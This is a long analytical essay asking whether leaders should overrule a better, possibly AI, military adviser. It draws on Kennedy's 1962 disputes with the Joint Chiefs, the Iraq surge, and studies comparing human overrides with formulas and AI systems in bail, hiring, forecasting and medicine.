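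The Chiefs had settled their advice beforehand. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, they wanted a surprise attack on a wide range of targets, continued air reconnaissance and a complete naval blockade. They would have told the British prime minister two hours before the attack. The heads of the army, navy and air force also favoured an invasion, while Taylor wanted only to be ready for one.

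Curtis LeMay of the air force argued that a blockade without an air strike would give the Soviets time to hide their missiles in the woods, and would then lead to war on worse terms. He compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. George Anderson of the navy pointed out that a blockade could do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba and would immediately bring a confrontation with Soviet ships. Earle Wheeler of the army thought that a strike, a blockade and an invasion together carried the lowest risk for the American people. David Shoup of the marines was less sure that the missiles were a problem. He said the Soviet Union had been able to hit the United States with far more weapons for many months, and nobody had proposed attacking Russia. But if Kennedy wanted to remove the threat, Shoup thought he should use enough force to finish the job.

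Kennedy was mainly worried about West Berlin, which the Western powers held deep inside East Germany and could not defend for long with conventional forces. If he bombed Cuba, he said, the Soviets could take Berlin in reply, and he could respond only with nuclear weapons. The allies would blame the Americans for losing the city over an island Europeans did not care about. He could not believe Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would let the Americans "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything".

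The Chiefs had also considered Berlin, and believed that weakness in Cuba would invite more pressure there. LeMay expected no reprisal if Washington made clear that it would fight. An October 17 paper by their advisory staff, included in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, predicted that the Soviets would stop short of seizing the city. So Kennedy and the Chiefs mostly disagreed about how a frightened opponent would behave, a subject on which military training gives no obvious advantage. Kennedy had spoken with the Soviet foreign minister the evening before and concluded that he could not predict how Moscow would respond.

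Accounts differ on how much the meeting affected Kennedy. According to the History News Network, he had come to reveal his decision, not to consult. Naftali and Zelikow note that he seemed less certain of the blockade afterwards and asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, to keep the air strike available. Bundy had switched to supporting a strike during the night, and several other civilians also supported one, including former secretary of state Dean Acheson and CIA director John McCone. Because the civilians were divided, the popular picture of cautious civilians restraining reckless generals is too simple, although the Chiefs were united.

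Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued for a blockade at a National Security Council meeting the next day. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), he said it would cause the least trouble with allies, avoid a surprise attack that went against American tradition, and avoid a sudden move that might provoke the Soviets into escalating towards general war. He admitted that it would cause political trouble at home and might make the country look weak. Kennedy added that more missiles would become ready to fire during the blockade.

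Kennedy chose the blockade, limited it to offensive weapons, and announced it on October 22. This was a modest substitution, because the Chiefs' plan already contained a blockade and reconnaissance. He kept weaker versions of both and vetoed the attack. Because a strike could not be undone, holding off preserved his options, and he could still order one later, though without surprise. He also accepted part of the Chiefs' reasoning. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* record that the general who would have led the attack wanted another 150 aircraft to hit the missiles and 500 for the whole job. Kennedy said that if he did strike, he would do the whole job.

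### October 27 and the Jupiter missiles

By Saturday, October 27, the Soviet ships had turned back, but work on the missile sites continued. Khrushchev now demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for withdrawing the Soviet missiles from Cuba. The Chiefs recommended a major air strike by Monday and an invasion seven days later, unless the Soviets disabled the missiles at once. That afternoon a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

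According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Taylor recommended bombing the responsible missile site the next day. Kennedy put off the decision. Two of the Chiefs agreed with him about the single site, though later accounts often present this as another case of the president restraining the military. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* records their response when Taylor raised the idea that evening. LeMay replied that they had "little to gain and a lot to lose", and Wheeler feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in return. Both men still wanted the full attack, and they objected to a small reprisal because it would provoke the Soviets without disarming them.

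Kennedy had not ruled out a reprisal either. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he told his advisers that night that if the Soviets fired on American planes the next day, the air force should destroy the anti-aircraft sites. He also called up 14,000 air reservists for a possible invasion. If the firing had continued for another day, Kennedy might have ordered the bombing he is remembered for refusing.

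In the meantime he made a secret offer through his brother Robert, the attorney general, who met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. The public part of the offer was a promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. The private part concerned the fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which were stationed there under a 1959 agreement (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998). According to Dobrynin's cable, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing the missiles from Turkey, but would need four or five months to do it and could say nothing about it in public.

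American officials insisted for decades that there had been no deal. In Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, he rejects any exchange made under pressure. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter and the memoir's editor, admitted that the original diary had been explicit about the deal and that he had cut the passage. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, name the nine American officials who knew. The nine did not include the vice president or any of the Joint Chiefs.

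Kennedy never asked the Chiefs about the assurance, so he did not overrule them on it. Taylor knew that the president was interested in a trade and told his colleagues that Kennedy seemed to be the only one in favour of it. The Chiefs' advice to attack on Monday assumed that the only alternative to force was a blockade that was not stopping work on the missile sites, but Kennedy had a third option that he kept from them. The secrecy also weakened the democratic check that Feaver relies on, because American voters could not judge a concession they had not heard of. For a generation, many people took the crisis as proof that firmness alone had worked.

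Khrushchev announced on Sunday morning that he would withdraw the missiles. LeMay had started the day trying to arrange a visit to the president to press for an attack. When the news arrived, he warned that the withdrawal might be a charade and still wanted to see the president, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 28*. The other Chiefs preferred to wait for new photographs.

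### What nobody in Washington knew

The Chiefs expected an invasion to bring heavy but manageable losses. Pentagon planners estimated 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if neither side used nuclear weapons. In early November Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plan was adequate under the same assumption, and that if the enemy used nuclear weapons, American forces would respond immediately with overwhelming nuclear force.

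Soviet forces had brought tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use, to Cuba. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. Some of the cruise missiles were 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo Bay. American analysts had photographed a Luna launcher on October 25 but discounted the possibility that its warheads were on the island, and they mistook the cruise missiles for a non-nuclear type. They also underestimated the number of Soviet troops, which was almost 43,000. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, gives the American estimate as 4,000, while McNamara later remembered it as 10,000.

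These discoveries are the main reason Kennedy's override now looks so wise. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet commanders would very likely have used the tactical weapons against a landing. The evidence is strong but not complete. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said the defence minister had authorised local commanders orally, but the minister never signed the written order. On October 27 Moscow forbade any use of the weapons without its permission. The Archive plausibly takes the ban as a sign that Moscow feared its commanders would act alone, but the ban would also have made some of them less likely to fire. An air strike without a landing might not have led to nuclear use, but the Chiefs intended to invade a week after the strike.

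Kennedy made the same mistake, because he knew nothing about the tactical warheads. He was protected by a general belief that leaders lose control once the shooting starts. On October 19 he told the Chiefs, "We've got to have some degree of control." Such a belief can guard against dangers that neither the leader nor the adviser has identified. But it can also stop a leader from acting when action would be right, and we can't tell from a single success how often that happens.

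The tapes also contain mistakes on both sides. LeMay thought the Soviets could hide the missiles in the woods, but Naftali and Zelikow point out that the mobile ones were far too large. Kennedy thought the Soviets would probably answer his blockade with one of Berlin, and they didn't. Anderson was right that a blockade would give the Soviets time. Their missile commander in Cuba later reported that by October 27 he could have fired from all 24 of his launchers. LeMay's claim that Moscow backed down when Washington stood firm partly fits the outcome, though Washington had also made a concession.

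### Luck and selection

The blockade could itself have ended in nuclear war. Soviet submarines in the area carried nuclear torpedoes, and the American navy, unaware of this, was forcing submarines to the surface. On October 27 another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. If either incident had escalated, historians might now blame Kennedy for ignoring his military advisers and prolonging the crisis. The peaceful ending also depended on Khrushchev's choice to withdraw. A good result is only weak evidence of a good decision when so much of the result was outside the leader's control.

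Cohen's examples were exceptional men, and PBS NewsHour asked him what happens to a country whose president lacks their gifts. He said the basic ideas still applied, because he most admired Lincoln's relentless common sense and willingness to ask basic questions, which one could look for even in an average leader. His answer is a fair defence of questioning advisers, but it does little to justify overruling them, because the difference between Lincoln and an average politician would matter a great deal when a leader overrules advice.

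A list of leaders who won wars also leaves out Hitler's orders to hold ground at Stalingrad, Johnson's management of the bombing of North Vietnam, and Churchill's diversion of troops to Greece in 1941. Admirers of the winners can't easily use the losers' record as evidence either, because critics interpret it differently. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books argues that the Joint Chiefs were right in 1965 when they told Johnson that China and the Soviet Union would probably not react violently to much heavier attacks on North Vietnam. That advice closely resembles what the Chiefs had told Kennedy about Cuba. If the reviewer is right, civilian caution corrected a military error over Cuba, but three years later the same caution overrode sound advice.

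The count should also include cases where civilians deferred too much. The New York Review of Books, following Cohen, blames the first President Bush for leaving the end of the 1991 Gulf War to General Norman Schwarzkopf without giving him instructions on the armistice. Schwarzkopf let the Iraqi army keep its helicopters, and it soon used them against the country's Shia population.

### The Iraq surge and the Cold War crises

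In late 2006 Iraq was sliding into civil war, and President George W. Bush was considering sending more troops, a policy that became known as the surge. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, uses published accounts and anonymous interviews with the people involved to test two schools of thought against this decision. "Professional supremacists" think the main wartime danger is that civilians will ignore or micromanage the military, while "civilian supremacists" think the main danger is that civilians will fail to direct it.

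Feaver finds that neither school would have produced the surge as it happened. Bush's key commanders recommended against it, so a president who deferred to them would not have sent the troops. But if Bush had simply imposed his will, the generals might have revolted and destroyed the political support the policy needed at home. Bush spent weeks persuading senior officers, promised them a larger army, and replaced the commander in Iraq with David Petraeus, who believed in the new approach. Feaver thinks this combination worked better than either deferring to the generals or overruling them would have.

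According to Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century*, Feaver was working for Bush at the time of the surge, and the journalist Tom Ricks attacked the article when it came out. Richard Betts and Michael Desch replied to it in *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (Betts, Desch and Feaver, 2011). Payne (2023) used the surge to study how presidents avoid the political penalty for seeming to go against the military. If presidents do this by bargaining to change the military's advice before they formally receive it, many decisions will never appear as clean overrides.

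The result of the surge is hard to judge too. Violence in Iraq fell sharply from the second half of 2007. Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, compared Bush to Lincoln in 1862 and Petraeus to Grant, and said the new approach had brought the country to the brink of victory. But Sunni tribes had begun to turn against al-Qaeda before the extra troops arrived, so it is hard to say how much the troops achieved. In 2014 the Islamic State captured about a third of Iraq, so a reasonable person could have rated the override higher in 2008 than in 2014.

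Betts had earlier come closer to a systematic count in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), which compared the advice of American officers and civilian officials across the decisions on using force between the Second World War and Vietnam. He found that officers were generally no keener than civilians to go to war. The two groups differed more once a war had begun, when officers wanted to use force quickly and on a large scale while civilians preferred gradual pressure. He also found that military advice had much more influence when officers opposed intervention than when they recommended it.

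On that evidence, officers advising on whether to fight are not usually as united in favour of attacking as the Chiefs were in 1962, though they do typically prefer a large attack to a small one. The finding about influence suggests that presidents mostly overruled officers as Kennedy did, to stop or limit the use of force. Betts studied a whole class of decisions and not only the famous successes, so his work largely avoids Cohen's problem of selection. But he measured how warlike the advice was and whether presidents followed it, not whether it was right. For most of the crises nobody could judge that, because nobody knows what the rejected option would have led to.

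### From human generals to a better adviser

Even a fair sample of overrides, with a favourable result, would not settle the question about a superhuman adviser. To learn whether past overrides helped in two-option decisions with roughly equal stakes, it would be enough to count how many were right and how many were wrong. Suppose that three in four were right, and that the officers' advice had been right 70% of the time. Leaders would then have rejected bad advice seven times as readily as good advice, so h/f would be 7. If the same leaders, with the same rates of rejection, had advisers who were right 95% of the time, only about 27% of their overrides would be right. (The figures are invented, since no such sample exists.)

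The advisers in these cases were human, and many of the errors that leaders caught were ordinary human ones. McClellan inflated the enemy's numbers, Halleck trusted a textbook that railways had made obsolete, and Duchêne was too proud of his ground to give any up. A much better adviser would make fewer such errors.

Greater military skill would have helped less at Fort Sumter or with Foch's demand for the Rhine. Scott correctly judged that the fort would fall, but Lincoln overruled him because he gave more weight than Scott did to who fired the first shot. Foch may have been right about the frontier's military value, but Clemenceau overruled him because he cared more than Foch did about whether the alliance would survive.

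## Studies of people overruling statistical predictions

Researchers have large samples of cases from courts, hospitals, hiring offices and supply chains in which people receive a formula's prediction and may reject it, but nobody has a fair sample of wartime overrides. Psychologists call a prediction *actuarial*, or mechanical, when a fixed rule produces it, and *clinical* when an expert reaches it by judgment. Someone who overrules a formula replaces an actuarial prediction with a clinical one. Whether that helps depends partly on which kind is usually more accurate, and psychologists have compared them for almost a century.

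### Formulas against experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison between expert judgement and statistical prediction back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole from Illinois prisons. For each offender, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, were considered favourable by experts. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

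In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, several other test results, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were less accurate for men.

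*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. Meehl scored one study for the experts, but after later critics corrected its statistics, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in every study. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 review in *Science* by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, covered nearly 100 studies and came to much the same conclusion.

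William Grove later collected 136 studies containing 617 comparisons between formulas and experts. They covered medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and business failures, among other things. He counted a study as a win for either side only if the gap was about as large as that between 60% and 50% accuracy. By that standard, the formulas won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which reported the full analysis, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

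The experts tied with the formula in nearly half the studies, but in most of the studies they had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more information than they did. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well the experts did against the formula. Grove and Meehl also looked for a field in which experts reliably did better, but the eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, and some of those results were probably luck.

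### Why a fixed rule does better

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a tired or distracted expert may not. A good formula also weights each fact by how well it predicted earlier results, whereas an expert may overweight a vivid but useless fact for a whole career.

An equation that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 separates these two problems. It gives the correlation between an expert's predictions and the real outcomes as

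G × R × K + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − K²).

R is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the best linear formula based on the available facts. K measures how consistently the expert uses those facts, and G measures how closely the expert's weights match the best ones. C is the correlation between what a linear formula leaves unexplained in the expert's predictions and what the best formula leaves unexplained in the outcomes. If the expert has useful *private knowledge*, it will appear in C.

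Suppose R is 0.6, and the expert has sensible weights (G = 0.9), is fairly consistent (K = 0.75) and knows nothing extra (C = 0). The expert's correlation with the outcomes is about 0.41, against 0.60 for the formula. A second formula that applied the expert's own weights with perfect consistency would reach 0.54, so in this example more of the shortfall comes from inconsistency than from bad weights. Lewis Goldberg found this kind of effect in 1970 with 29 clinicians who used a personality test to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. Most of the formulas that imitated individual clinicians were more accurate than the clinicians.

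To match the formula, the expert in the example would need a C of about 0.37, which is a lot of useful private knowledge. A leader with a better adviser would need even more, because R is higher.

Formulas have often used human judgments as inputs. In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 points, including impressionistic ones such as the patient's type of character, and a scale added up the ratings to predict how each patient would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients. The staff's own overall predictions were right for about 45%, even though they probably had some influence over how the hospital later recorded the results. The staff evidently noticed things that mattered but were bad at adding them up. This is a reason for a leader to pass on observations, such as an ally's private doubts, and let a better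 adviser work out what follows from them.

### Experts who see the formula's answer

These studies compare experts with formulas, but a leader would see the AI adviser's recommendation before deciding. Grove and Meehl think that using both, as people sometimes recommend, evades the problem, because someone still has to choose between the formula and the expert when they disagree about a patient.

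Dawes, Faust and Meehl described a 1984 experiment in which clinicians could follow or overrule a decision rule for recognising progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. The rule got 83% of new cases right. Working alone, inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. When the researchers showed them the rule's answers, the inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%. Both groups would have done better by always following the rule. The experienced clinicians improved more, apparently because they followed it more.

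### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Clinicians in laboratory studies have little at stake, so records from real workplaces are more informative. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and introduced an online job test at different times in 131 locations. Managers learned only whether an applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. The firms encouraged managers to use the result but let them decide whom to hire.

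The researchers judged hires by how long they stayed. After a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 15% longer. Among managers who had similar applicants to choose from, those who went against the test more often made worse hires on average. If the managers had mostly been using good private knowledge, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

This evidence is weaker on individual decisions than on managers' habits, because a manager with a poor record may still have made some excellent exceptions. Managers might also have wanted something other than long service, although Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that they were accepting shorter service in return for more productive workers. The headline of an article in the trade publication ERE, *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, overstates the study's findings, which cover one kind of job and do not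 include hiring by test alone.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Researchers like to study this decision because judges make it often and it is clear within months whether a released defendant comes to court or is arrested again. But researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so when a judge jails someone whom a formula would have released, nobody can say for certain whether the formula was wrong.

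Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using several hundred thousand New York City cases. Some judges were much more lenient than others, though they saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and used an algorithm to select the riskiest for jail until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The study compares the algorithm with judges who had never seen it, so it does not measure overrides.

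*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides by judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who received a risk score and a recommendation for every defendant. The score was a sum of points for factors such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions. About 60 judges worked there in rotation between October 2016 and March 2020. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

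A judge can depart from the formula by being stricter or more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values, not an error. So the researchers compared each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. This was possible because the rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the results of more lenient judges indicated how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

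On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. For the latter group, the ratio h/f defined earlier was at most about 1, which is too low for their overrides to improve on any adviser that is right more than half the time.

The other 10% of judges beat the formula. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information the formula lacked. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also outperformed a second formula that the researchers built to imitate the judges' decisions,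 which suggests that they knew something useful when they departed from their usual patterns. The weaker judges did worse than the formula that imitated them, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had.

After hearing about someone who had committed a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, weaker judges also released fewer of the defendants they saw next, even though those defendants had nothing to do with the earlier case. The drop was about 12 percentage points at the lowest point on NBER's chart. The better judges did not react this way. A president who has just been through a foreign-policy disaster might overrule advice about the next crisis for equally poor reasons.

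The successful minority shows that a person can improve on a formula, but it included only about six of the 60 judges (10%). They would have been hard to identify beforehand, because years on the bench, political affiliation and demographics didn't distinguish them, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Leaders have no better way of knowing whether they belong to such a minority, and they will rarely make enough comparable decisions to find out.

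The judges might also have done better in another setting. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing itself usually took under five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that was not on paper. On the other hand, the formula was crude, and a better one would have been harder to improve on.

Angelova and colleagues mention similar studies of doctors, with mixed results. In one, most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification, and many doctors did no better than chance at choosing when to depart from them. In another, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. They may have known when the guidelines did not fit, although doctors can also be overconfident about their own families.

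### Planners who adjusted demand forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods usually use software to forecast demand for each product, then let planners adjust the forecasts. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. This is the most favourable large record of human overrides discussed in this section.

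Large changes to the forecasts tended to improve their accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. This is probably because a planner needs a reason for a large change, such as a promotion missing from the software's data, but can make a small one on a vague feeling. Downward changes also helped far more often than upward ones. Planners raised forecasts too readily, and their upward changes were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attributed to optimism.

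The planners had an advantage over the judges because their software mostly projected past sales forward and lacked data on much of what the company was about to do. If that data had included the promotions, the planners would have had less to add. A leader whose AI military adviser reads all the same reports would be in a position more like the judges', except when the leader has learned something that never went into a report.

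Requiring planners to write down a specific reason for each change would probably prevent many of the small, harmful ones. The same rule would be easy to apply to a leader's overrides, and would create a record for judging those overrides later.

### A hundred experiments with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Many tested several versions of the task, so the analysis contains 370 results. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, as a leader would with an AI adviser.

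The researchers compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, which is a demanding baseline. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A g of −0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation below the baseline.

| Results included | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
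|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Humans better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The second row is the relevant one for a superhuman adviser. When the AI outperformed the human, the two together did clearly worse than the AI alone but much better than the human alone (g = 0.74).

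One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, and in two of them the AI was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%. They changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a net loss of four per 100 reviews. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs. People were better at recognising the AI's mistakes on the bird photographs than on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, a leader whose adviser is better than every general will be poor at choosing when to overrule it.

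Two popular remedies, showing people how confident the AI was and showing them an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments tried dividing the work in advance so that the AI did only the parts it does better. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

The individual results varied widely, and most of the variation was real rather than sampling error. The researchers also point out that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent the rare mistakes that do the most harm. That is the best defence of a leader's veto against this evidence, but it depends on leaders catching the disastrous errors in particular, and the meta-analysis didn't test whether people do.

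The findings on demand planners seem to contradict one of these results. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the meta-analysis, lists demand forecasting among the tasks in which people with AI often did worse than AI alone. Private knowledge probably explains this difference too, because participants in experiments usually have no promotion or lost customer to know about.

### Studies with chatbots

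Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were done before doctors and forecasters began to use large language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American doctors a set of difficult cases and let half of them use OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who used it gained little of its advantage.

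*GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), by the same group, reports a more encouraging result. Ninety-two doctors decided how to manage a patient, which is closer to a leader's job than diagnosis is because many plans are defensible. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so their involvement apparently neither hurt nor measurably improved its results on these cases.

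Advice can also go wrong before anybody overrules it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. Language models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Some left out important symptoms, and some did not take up a correct suggestion. Similarly, a president who describes a crisis badly may get advice that doesn't fit it, even from a superb adviser.

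Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) that people who could consult a GPT-4 assistant made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than those of people with a weaker model. A version of the assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped about as much. This would be surprising if the benefit came from the quality of the advice. People may have gained simply from discussing the question, which would support Cohen's case for dialogue more than it would support either obeying or overruling.

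These results broadly agree with the meta-analysis. People usually do better with a strong model than without one, but they seldom do better than the model alone. All four studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the loss from overruling has probably grown, unless people have become better at spotting errors.

### Why people reject good advice, or follow bad

*Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) named one common reason for false overrides. In most of its experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Participants also chose whether to bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster (often themselves), and some first saw the model's predictions and the results. These participants were less likely than the others to choose the model, even when they had just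 seen it beat the human. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made a similar mistake.

People would react this way even to a very good adviser, because one that is right 95% of the time still makes memorable mistakes. After one public failure, a leader might reject far more of its advice than the failure justified. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. They also made better forecasts, because those who stayed close to the model did better than those who abandoned it. But a decision on whether to bomb something is yes or no, so it can't be adjusted slightly the way a forecast can.

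*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But American national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

People also make the opposite mistake of deferring to a machine that is wrong. One player at the Army War College accepted a flawed plan because the machine had approved it. The same leader could make both mistakes, and one would not make up for the other.

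Judges also respond to the risk a decision may pose to them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, presumably because a mistake is easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it.

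In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Like these judges, an elected leader with a famously accurate AI adviser would risk more blame for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it. That pressure would reduce mistaken overrides but also discourage justified ones, and the bail results give no reason to think that leaders under pressure become better at telling the two apart.

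### How war differs

Political forecasting is probably the closest of the well-studied tasks to military strategy. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 specialists on questions such as whether a government would fall or a country's military spending would rise. As a group they did worse than simple statistical rules, including one that just projected recent trends, so the experts' weakness extends beyond parole boards and hospitals. But Tetlock's experts were only predicting events and were not responsible for choosing a response.

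War offers few repeated cases. Burgess had 3,000 parolees to study, while the nuclear powers have gone through only a handful of serious crises, each under different conditions. This makes it harder for an AI adviser to become superhuman by learning from past results, and harder for anyone to prove that it has. It is also harder to tell whether a leader is good at overruling the adviser, since the bail researchers needed more than three years of records from a busy court to establish which judges were good at overruling a formula.

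Leaders also get slow and often ambiguous feedback. A firm learns within a year or two whether a new employee stayed, but the Iraq surge looked different in 2014 than it had in 2008. Most of the bail judges overruled the formula badly even though they had thousands of cases. Leaders get less practice and worse feedback than those judges, so they have little chance to learn to do better.

The studies also depend on an agreed measure of success. Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied had a single legal goal of releasing most people while keeping misconduct low. The researchers note that sentencing judges' overrides are much harder to assess because those judges may pursue several goals at once. Leaders at war also have several goals, as Clemenceau did over the Rhine, so evidence about false overrides applies to their factual judgments and hardly at all to their choice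 of goals. Strategy also involves inventing options, and the meta-analysis found no clear loss when people and AI created something together.

The largest difference between these studies and war is that an enemy would study an AI adviser's habits and look for situations in which it reliably gives bad advice, whereas shoppers don't change how much shampoo they buy to make a forecast wrong. The consistency that lets a formula beat a clinician would then become a weakness. If the adviser always recommended a retreat when fuel fell below a certain level, the enemy would attack the fuel supply. A leader who sometimes overruled the adviser would be harder to predict, but so would an adviser that chose at random among equally good plans, and random choice doesn't require the leader to know when the advice is wrong.

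## What a leader knows that the adviser does not

The demand planners who improved on their software seem to have done so mostly when they knew of something missing from its data, such as a promotion. Private knowledge of this kind is the strongest ordinary ground for overruling a better adviser, because even a highly skilled adviser can't account for a decisive fact it doesn't have. Political leaders do have such knowledge, but people often think they have it when they don't, and experiments show that they handle it badly even when they do.

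### The broken leg

The standard example comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 book. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, a sociologist's equation for predicting who will go to the cinema gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep trusting the equation. A *broken-leg cue* is a fact like this one, rare and decisive but absent from the formula. Each such fact is too rare to be worth including in an equation, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a fair number of cases.

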